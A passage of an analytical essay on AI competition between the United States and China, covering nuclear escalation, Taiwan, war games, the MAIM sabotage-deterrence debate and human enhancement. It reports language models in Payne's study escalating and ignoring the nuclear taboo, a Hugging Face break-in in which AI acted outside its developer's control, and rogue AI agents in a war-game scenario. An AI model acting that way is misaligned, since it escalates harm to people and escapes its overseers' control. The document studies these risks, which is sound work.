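Kreps's argument depends on the race being both fast and open, which seems an unlikely combination. Governments that thought a few months' lead was decisive would have strong reason to hide their progress. A fast, secret race would have the dangers Brundage describes without the clarity Kreps hopes for.

### Faster crises and automated decisions

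Competition also pushes armed forces to adopt AI quickly. A commander whose enemy uses AI to choose targets within seconds has little time to consult anyone. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists common fears among strategists, including that autonomous weapons could start "flash wars" by accident and that defence planners could rely on recommendations they can't explain.

The worst case would be automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand" to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision. Rendall and colleagues consider the system a precedent for automating launches, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. A state that feared a disarming first strike would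 have the strongest motive, since an automated response is harder to prevent.

RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) cites an agreement between the American and Chinese leaders in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but it does not cover the steps leading up to that decision. A president could still have only five minutes to decide, using an AI system's assessment of whether an attack was under way.

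Rendall and colleagues describe several ways such an assessment could go wrong. Adversaries can manipulate AI systems with carefully designed inputs, and people may trust the systems too much in a crisis. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that during the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed all leaders act rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided because they had some understanding of what the other side was feeling.

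RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that deliberate attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the ability to tell who was responsible. If an early-warning system stops working during a crisis and its operators can't tell a fault from sabotage, they may take the failure for the start of an attack.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

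China would probably gain little AI capability by invading Taiwan. The island's chip factories depend on foreign equipment, materials and engineers, and might not survive the fighting. But a war could also cut off the supply to American companies, which rely on the best Taiwanese chips more than Chinese companies do because American export controls restrict sales to China. A Chinese government convinced it was losing a decisive race might therefore see destroying the factories as a way to slow its rival. Export controls add to the danger by giving China less to lose if the factories stop working.

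However, China would still suffer badly, since its manufacturers use many ordinary Taiwanese chips and a war would disrupt most of its trade. Its claim to Taiwan is also much older than the competition over AI. AI is more likely to affect when a crisis occurs, and how much each side thinks is at stake, than to cause a war by itself. That effect will shrink if the United States and China make more of their advanced chips at home.

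### Could AI make war less likely?

AI might also help governments avoid wars that start from a mistake. Kreps calls AGI a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve predictions and reduce misunderstandings. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might be less prone than human leaders to bias and emotion, and could help monitor arms control agreements. The American team in Swaine's simulation would have benefited from an AI adviser that could accurately explain how a troop movement would look in Beijing.

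They also suggest that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments. If that worked, it would remove the central problem in Fearon's argument, because the rising side could guarantee that it would not exploit its future strength. But each government would have to trust the AI that enforced the promise. Neither would probably trust a system built by the other, so they might have to build or inspect one together.

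Better information does not help when the problem is that a state cannot credibly commit. In the numerical example, A attacks even though A and B both know the odds exactly. The benefits also depend on mature and trusted AI, but the fear of falling behind could be strongest before such AI exists.

### What war games can show

Nobody has lived through a crisis over superintelligence, so researchers ask people to act one out. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants recommend how the American government should respond to an imagined emergency:

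- **Two Moonshots.** Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a special advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures.
- **Robot Insurgency.** Participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it.
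- **Societal Warfare.** This scenario had China exploiting Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then moving on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials and others. Players struggled to decide who was behind the events, and what to do, quickly enough to be useful.

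The Two Moonshots result fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about beliefs. The evidence is only suggestive, because the participants were giving advice in an exercise, but it comes from people's choices rather than a theoretical framework.

RAND has since designed a game about preventive attack itself, Breakwater, which it introduces in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). RAND uses the game to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND offers initial observations and hypotheses from the first plays. In an earlier game, which RAND describes in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), players act as national leaders trying to absorb AGI into their societies while dealing with economic,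 military and cultural problems.

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed outside RAND, players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years of AI development. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game's world, and players usually had to cooperate to avoid catastrophe, despite strong reasons to compete.

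Some exercises now use AI as a player. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one from July 2026 in which members of two U.S. House committees played the American government and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the members had to respond to simulated attacks on American infrastructure. Such an agent may imitate past Chinese operations well, but it has no past example of how China acts when it fears American superintelligence.

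In a 2026 study by Payne, three leading language models acted as opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models often ignored the taboo against using nuclear weapons, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to give way or withdraw.

These results are not a reliable forecast of what an AI adviser would do in a real war. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and they argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that researchers do not yet know what causes the escalation. The models might have learned it from books about nuclear strategy, or they might be responding to the way the game describes winning, and each cause would need a different remedy. Until researchers know the cause, the results are a good reason to keep such models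 away from nuclear decisions.

Games with human players have a similar weakness. The designers make the most important assumptions, which are whether AGI arrives, how fast it improves and how much power it brings. If the rules make the first country dominant, players will naturally race or attack. The players also know that no one will die. Seven or even 43 games are too few to treat the share that end in war as a probability. Games are much more useful for finding practical problems, such as officials meaning different things by "AGI" or being unable to work out in time who attacked them.

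### Can a leader reassure its rivals?

In the collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. A country can protect its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they have less reason to attack. Some strategists rely on threats, including the threat to sabotage a rival's project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

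Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine reassurance in the most detail. They start from the fear that the United States would use powerful AI to "trample" other countries, meaning to destroy their sovereignty. They doubt that AI would make this possible, but a rival that thought it could be trampled might risk nuclear war to prevent it. They ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to trample others even if it became able to.

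They see two main difficulties with such promises. First, a promise has to remain worth keeping after the country has become far more powerful. If the United States pledged a trillion dollars as a guarantee and AI then multiplied its economy, losing the money might no longer matter. An aggressive government could also make the same promise as a peaceful one, then wait until it was powerful enough to break it. Second, governments change. A rival might believe the current president but still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would affect anyone's intentions.

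Public promises alone are therefore weak. Leaders who break them may lose their reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. They call the stronger alternative a foreclosure guarantee: an action that would make trampling very difficult or impossible afterwards. Their suggestions include:

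- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave
- using hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities
- changing who may use powerful AI inside the government, and the rules on who can take the country to war
- more speculatively, escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically

A rival would need a way to check these measures. Chinese inspectors could read a published specification, for example, but they couldn't easily confirm that a secret military model followed it.

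Reassurance does not have to be complete, however. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that it would last. Each doubt reduces the trust they need. In the earlier example, suppose A now holds 0.7 of the disputed value, and B would let A keep it after the shift if B turned out to be restrained. If a war costs 0.1, A has to be about 82% sure of B's restraint to prefer peace. If a war costs 0.5, about 25% is enough. A war between nuclear powers would be extremely destructive, so even modest reassurance could make a difference.

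Patell and Guest argue that this would benefit the United States too, by making it less likely to fight a terrible war, though some Americans would call it an unnecessary concession. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even when this reduced its ability to win. They focus on the American government, although companies build the leading systems, partly because foreign governments may not see much difference between the two. For example, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

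*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts more emphasis on resilience. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes. In RAND's podcast about the strategy, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger warns that countries may act unpredictably out of fear about the future. A country that expects to withstand a rival's advances has less reason to panic about them. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that destroying a few would achieve little.

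Protecting AI chips from attack can make it harder to reassure a rival. If the United States moved its chips into many hidden or underground sites, China would find it harder to attack them, but also harder to see what they were for. Spare capacity at known sites would avoid some of this problem, since it would make an attack less useful without hiding the project.

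## Can the threat of sabotage hold the competition in check?

Unlike Frelinger and Mueller, who would make AI projects harder to attack, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would leave them exposed, so that any state making a bid for world dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It is the central part of their *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also includes nonproliferation and competitiveness.

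### Why a rival would turn to sabotage

Suppose that country A starts a project to build superintelligence alone. If the project succeeds, A may be able to dominate country B. If A loses control of the AI, B is in danger anyway. B therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it fears that A's leaders will use the AI against it or only that A's engineers will be careless. A knows this, so it has less reason to start.

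Hendrycks and colleagues expect B to begin with mild measures and move on to harsher ones if those fail:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they say they are not calling on anyone to attack.

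They describe MAIM as the default condition, because states can already spy on and sabotage each other's projects without any treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why these projects are vulnerable. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its AI research.

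Some critics found it unclear whether MAIM was a forecast or a proposal. Oscar Delaney, who listed its premises for the research organisation IAPS, thinks it is both. The forecast is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop any country from building superintelligence alone. The proposal is that governments should make this standoff more stable, because it is the safest realistic way to develop superintelligence slowly. Someone who fears nuclear war above all could accept the forecast but reject the proposal.

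### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, and find each of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. The most important differences are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance or loss of control |
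| What the response threatens | The attacker's cities | The AI project, at least at first |
| How visible the trigger is | Sensors can detect incoming missiles | Much of the progress is in software |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether the threat survives a first move | Yes, if enough weapons are well hidden | Perhaps not, since a finished superintelligence might block any sabotage |

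Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are wrong to judge MAIM as a threat of retaliation. B would act before A's project succeeded, so B's ability to retaliate afterwards is irrelevant. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of losing the project discourages A even if A doesn't know who would attack it.

This answers two of the seven points, but at a price. In nuclear deterrence, waiting is safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a formula for how valuable a prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike:

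$$V^* = \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here *I* is the cost of striking, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth about 12 when *π* is 90%, 102 when it is 50%, and 910 when it is 10%. Well-hidden weapons therefore make a first strike pointless, and both sides can wait. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race has no such protection. The winner dominates completely if it controls its AI, and both sides suffer if it doesn't.

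Complete domination is a strong assumption, since the loser may still have working nuclear weapons. But MAIM's supporters also expect states to act first because they believe waiting could be fatal. Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM makes first strikes part of the system.

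It is also unclear how much the threat of sabotage deters. In an earlier RAND essay, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If an attempt costs a tenth of what success is worth to the country, it is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it.

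Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if a determined rival ignores it, because the rival has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows its research. In the example, if protection raised the cost of the attempt to 0.4, a 60% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the rival. That works only if the protection doesn't reduce the chance of successful sabotage by as much as it raises the cost. The threat of a wider war would deter more strongly, but MAIM would then depend on the danger it is meant to contain.

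### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the default condition to stay safe by itself. They want rivals to tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also want states to get better at sabotaging AI projects by limited means, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. They recommend that states put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

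Over time, inspections could replace some of the spying. A government might confirm where a rival's chips are, or let an AI system inspect a data centre and report only whether it found a forbidden project. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence would give states a reason to accept such checks, because the alternative would be worse. They present MAIM as a way to gain some years until a more verifiable arrangement is ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the standoff could eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with the benefits shared.

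The other two parts of the strategy, nonproliferation and competitiveness, deal with problems that mutual sabotage can't solve. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorist groups, which have no data centres to threaten. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, companies would protect their models from theft, and safeguards would prevent customers from using AI to make weapons. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces without trying to dominate the world. For the United States, this would include making more advanced chips at home, in case a war cut off supplies from Taiwan.

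These aims sometimes conflict. IAPS suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. But nonproliferation requires security that keeps out criminals and terrorists. A company would have to stop every thief except the best-equipped governments, and a model stolen by one of those governments may spread further. Competitiveness is also hard to separate from a bid for dominance, since the same chips can run a bank's customer service or an automated research laboratory.

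### The missing red line

States can recognise a nuclear attack, but they have no comparable point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because a country could make its AI slightly better every month without ever taking a large step that its rival could react to.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research on the next generation of AI. They think a huge number of AI systems doing this in a rival state would clearly justify sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replies that such a process might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that it would take months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

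They are probably right about speed, since a takeoff of days looks unlikely. But a takeoff could also be too slow for MAIM. As IAPS notes, a very fast takeoff might catch China unawares, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM works best between these extremes, when China has time to act and still has reason to fear such a lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

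In both examples, though, everyone recognises the act as hostile. Companies train AI models every day for ordinary reasons, so a country might cross its rival's line without knowing it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, limited sabotage would serve as the warning. This is in tension with their claim that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried it out. If engineers mistake the sabotage for a software fault, or blame criminals, they won't take it as a warning from Beijing.

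### Watching a rival's software

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by Abecassis, identifies a key assumption, that rivals can notice dangerous progress and stop it before it produces AI more capable than humans. (MIRI itself favours an international halt.) Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model developed much more cheaply than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

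Arnold worries about errors in both directions. American spies could miss a new algorithm and let China build superintelligence first. Or they could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and set off an attack.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making a secret bid for dominance in any year. Its opponent's spies detect 90% of such bids, but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years with no bid. Only about one alarm in six would then be real. A government that waited for better evidence would act on fewer false alarms, but it might wait too long to stop a real bid.

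More spying would help, but agents who find out how far a rival has got can also steal its methods, and each side would have good reason to mislead the other about its progress. China may find spying easier, because security at American laboratories is poor and Chinese companies have close ties to their government. But Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which gives Americans some view of what those companies can do.

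Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The proposal includes inspections, which would reduce the danger. This is a fair defence of the finished system, but in the years before inspections exist, governments following MAIM would have to prepare attacks based on the poor information Arnold describes.

### Buried and scattered data centres

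A country might also put its project out of reach of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training spread over many sites, and point out that a country can rebuild what it loses. Better hardware and algorithms would also make smaller projects more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that a deterrence regime is therefore likely to be temporary.

MAIM's defenders largely accept this, since they want the standoff only as a temporary measure. For now, the most powerful AI needs a lot of hardware concentrated in a few places. IAPS adds that burying or scattering the hardware would take a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up anyway. China might also corrupt a model during training, or claim to have done so, leaving the American government unable to trust its own AI with military work.

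Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection of data centres as evidence of hostile intent, especially if the country also refused to negotiate or allow inspections. But a country may have other reasons to protect them. After Iran's attacks on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf, any prudent operator would want better defences. A rival following Hendrycks and Khoja's advice would have to decide whether the new defences were meant to stop missiles in an ordinary war or to protect a bid for dominance.

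### Would anyone dare attack a nuclear power?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues don't find the threat credible. In their view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A cyberattack would be easier, but the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

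The United States could try to deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation for it, while protecting its AI projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe this policy as risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. If China believed the promise, its threat of sabotage would do very little to deter the United States.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the lower steps. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it, so neither needs a new doctrine to begin. Delaney adds that most Americans don't consider world dominance a priority and would much rather avoid a nuclear war. China could make concessions easier by also slowing its own projects.

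The defenders are more convincing about covert sabotage. A few months' delay would be hard to blame on anyone with confidence, and an American president would hesitate to start a war over it. The critics are more convincing about missile strikes, for which Iran is a poor comparison because it had no nuclear weapons. MAIM therefore seems more credible as a way to slow a project down than as a way to end one that a nuclear power is determined to finish.

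The motive for sabotage also depends on whether superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it wouldn't, China could let the United States build it first and remain secure against conquest, as Fearon argues. China would still be in danger if the United States lost control of its AI, since nuclear weapons can't deter an uncontrolled AI. MAIM's argument that states will sabotage a rival's project for fear of losing control of the AI may therefore be stronger than its argument that they will do so for fear the rival will succeed. But only leaders who take loss of control seriously would act on that fear, and they would have the same reason to stop their own projects.

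### From sabotage to war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that mutual threats to attack over ambiguous evidence could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's AI with near-paranoia and might misread what it saw. According to AI Frontiers, this could get worse because a side that thinks its rival is about to sabotage its project may decide to strike first, and the other side knows this.

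The RAND critics also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, because the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that others could consider its project an act of war. Few governments would agree under current norms, because they regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once officials understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

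More broadly, they reply that superintelligence creates the danger of war whatever doctrine governments adopt. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that deterrence raises the risk of escalation, but so does a race, and deterrence at least gives researchers more time to make AI safe.

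Whether MAIM raises the overall risk of war depends on what leaders would do without it. If they would panic on discovering a rival's project, agreed limits and mild first responses would make a crisis less dangerous. If they would ignore the project, MAIM faces the dilemma Clark described, because explaining the danger to them could start a conflict.

### How likely is it to work?

Delaney's list for IAPS breaks the forecast into three premises and gives his own estimates. In his example the United States leads and China is the rival, though the roles could be reversed:

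| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China's sabotage causes a serious delay but the United States does not back down. The United States might then only move its projects to better-protected sites, but it might also go to war. So on his estimates, sabotage that causes a serious delay leads to restraint in about three cases out of five.

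These numbers are one researcher's judgement, and they depend on each other in ways a simple list doesn't show. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight, and the United States may never openly race if it expects that China would attack and the United States would give in. If deterrence worked perfectly, no sabotage would take place, so there would be little trace of deterrence working.

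### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, to arrive earlier in some fields than in others, and to need several new technical approaches. No country would then face a single moment when its rival was about to gain control of everything. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own, and attacks between great powers would do nothing to prevent those.

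He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists with AI-designed biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the promises would not be enough, but thinks other confidence-building measures could follow from them.
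- **Intelligence.** Each government would watch closely for rapid progress abroad, for misuse and for signs of AI escaping control, and would improve its ability to trace attacks.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would keep up in AI, so that it never became desperate enough to attack.
- **Resilience.** Data centres would be harder to find and destroy, and society would be better prepared for disruption. This is the part he considers most important.

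Resilience is meant to ensure, as hidden submarines did in the Cold War, that no attacker could expect to get away with a first strike. Mazarr and Hendrycks agree more than their terms suggest, since both want governments to talk, watch each other's progress and stay competitive. Their main practical disagreement is whether data centres should be easy or hard to attack.

That disagreement follows from their forecasts. In a gradual transition, Mazarr's proposal is clearly safer, since neither side would need to threaten anything. In a fast one, a country that had followed his advice would have hidden and well-defended data centres, and its rival would have only that country's promise not to use them to seek dominance. Mazarr says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for such a moment, but resilience to a cyberattack or an epidemic would not protect a country against a rival whose weapons were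 several generations ahead.

### What has changed in 2026

Events in 2026 made loss of control a more believable motive for sabotage. The Hugging Face break-in gave foreign officials a real example of AI acting outside its developer's control, though it was far less serious than the catastrophe MAIM assumes. The break-in, which did not shift power between states, also fits Mazarr's forecast from early that year of a series of separate AI emergencies, possibly beginning within months.

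It now looks easier to measure how close a company is to the proposed red line, but harder to decide where the line should be. A rival needs no spies to track the share of Anthropic's research that AI does, as long as Anthropic keeps publishing honest figures. But that share rose steeply this year with no obvious point at which China should have objected. A government that waits until the share reaches 100% may act too late, while one that acts at 50% would be attacking a company whose researchers still do much of the work.

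Iran's attacks confirmed that data centres are vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about peacetime sabotage, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to prevent superintelligence.

MAIM's weakest premise is still that governments see a rival's lead as a threat to their survival. Mazarr observed in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to see it that way, and the loosening of American chip controls supports him. But Chinese laboratories have complained that they may never catch up, which points the other way. If China's leaders came to share that fear and to believe that the American lead would be permanent, they would have the motive for sabotage that MAIM assumes.

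## Would enhanced humans or emulated brains change the competition?

A country could try to make its own people more intelligent, or copy their minds, instead of building a new kind of mind. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human capacities such as intelligence, health and lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and Bostrom co-founded one of the movement's main organisations in 1998.

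Strategic analyses cover some transhumanist projects because they might lead to superintelligence by another route, and others because they might produce people clever enough to keep AI under control. *SRG 4*, another set of notes from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists his five routes: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and better-organised groups of people. Having several routes makes it more likely that someone will eventually reach superintelligence, though most of them probably lead to machine superintelligence anyway.

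### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics already test embryos for diseases caused by a single gene. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) considered what would happen if parents could also select for intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, gives the main figures. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population, and the paper used 7.5 for embryos from the same parents. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Each additional embryo adds less, and the same calculation gives 4.2 points for the best of two and 18.8 for the best of a hundred.

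In practice, parents can only choose by a genetic score, which predicts IQ imperfectly. If the score explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ across the population, the gain from the best of ten is roughly

$$1.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{R^2/2}$$

*R*² is halved because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings. A score that explained half the differences would give Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points. A score that explained a third would give about 9, the upper bound in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis. The upper bound in a simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is 6, equivalent to a score that explains about 14%. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the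 time, with a wide range of outcomes for any one child.

Even these lower figures come from models. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, points out that screening for traits that depend on many genes is still experimental, with little clinical data behind it.

A few IQ points could still matter at the top of the range, where a country finds its leading scientists. But if one birth in fifty used embryo selection and gained 6 points, the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 145 would rise by only about 4%. A child conceived in 2027 would not finish a doctorate until the mid-2050s, long after many of the dates forecasters give for AGI. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years.

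They also described a much stronger method, iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Ten rounds would take about five years. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article, suggests that this could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. According to *SRG 4*, genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But the children would be less closely related to the people raising them, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. Biologists have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but doing the same safely with human cells is much harder.

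Even a successful human enhancement programme would give rivals about twenty years to copy it before the first enhanced children were old enough to do research. Such a slow shift in power is much less likely to cause a war than an intelligence explosion would be.

### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Unlike embryo selection, it could work on adults. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that people need to merge with AI to avoid becoming obsolete. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) gives a safety argument for merging: if AI grew around a human core, there would be no separate agent whose goals had to match ours. But the paper adds that the human at the core might not share everyone else's goals. Governments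 would therefore still have to worry about the goals of a dictator who merged with AI.

Bostrom doubts that brain-computer interfaces will lead to superintelligence. Implants require risky brain surgery, and eyes, ears and fingers already move information in and out of the brain well. Faster input would not help much if thinking about the information is the slow part. One person also could not download another's knowledge directly, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

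The devices so far support him. By September 2025 Neuralink had implanted about a dozen people, all with severe paralysis, who could control computers by thought. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease speak through a computer at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth the speed of ordinary conversation. This greatly helps someone who has lost his speech, but no implant yet makes a healthy person better at research or strategy.

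Armed forces are still interested. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme to develop brain-machine interfaces that need no surgery, so that healthy personnel could control drones or cyber defences. A 2019 US Army study, *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, judged that enhanced eyesight and hearing, computer-assisted muscle control and two-way brain-machine links would be feasible by 2050. In 2021 the American government restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, alleging that China was using biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry". This allegation came from a rival and doesn't show that such weapons work.

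*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, a 2021 study by the British and German defence ministries, makes the clearest argument for racing, warning that countries may have to develop augmentation or lose influence, prosperity and security to those that do. The study mostly considers better soldiers and better teams of people and machines, not superintelligence. Even so, its reasoning could start a race before anyone has shown that augmentation gives a decisive advantage.

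### Scanning and running a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer so that it thinks as the original did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole brain emulation*, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They distinguish emulation from simulation, which only reproduces outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that the memory was missing.

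The work has three parts:

1. **Recording.** While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons and stimulate some of them to see how the others respond.
2. **Scanning.** After death, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons and their connections, and people correct its mistakes.
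3. **Modelling and running.** Researchers write equations for each neuron and connection, and adjust them to fit the recordings. They then test the model on recordings it hasn't seen, or let it control a simulated body.

Scientists have mapped all the connections in the brains of a roundworm and several adult fruit flies. They have scanned whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the maps in 2025. In April 2025 an American collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 500 million connections. A human brain has over a million times that volume.

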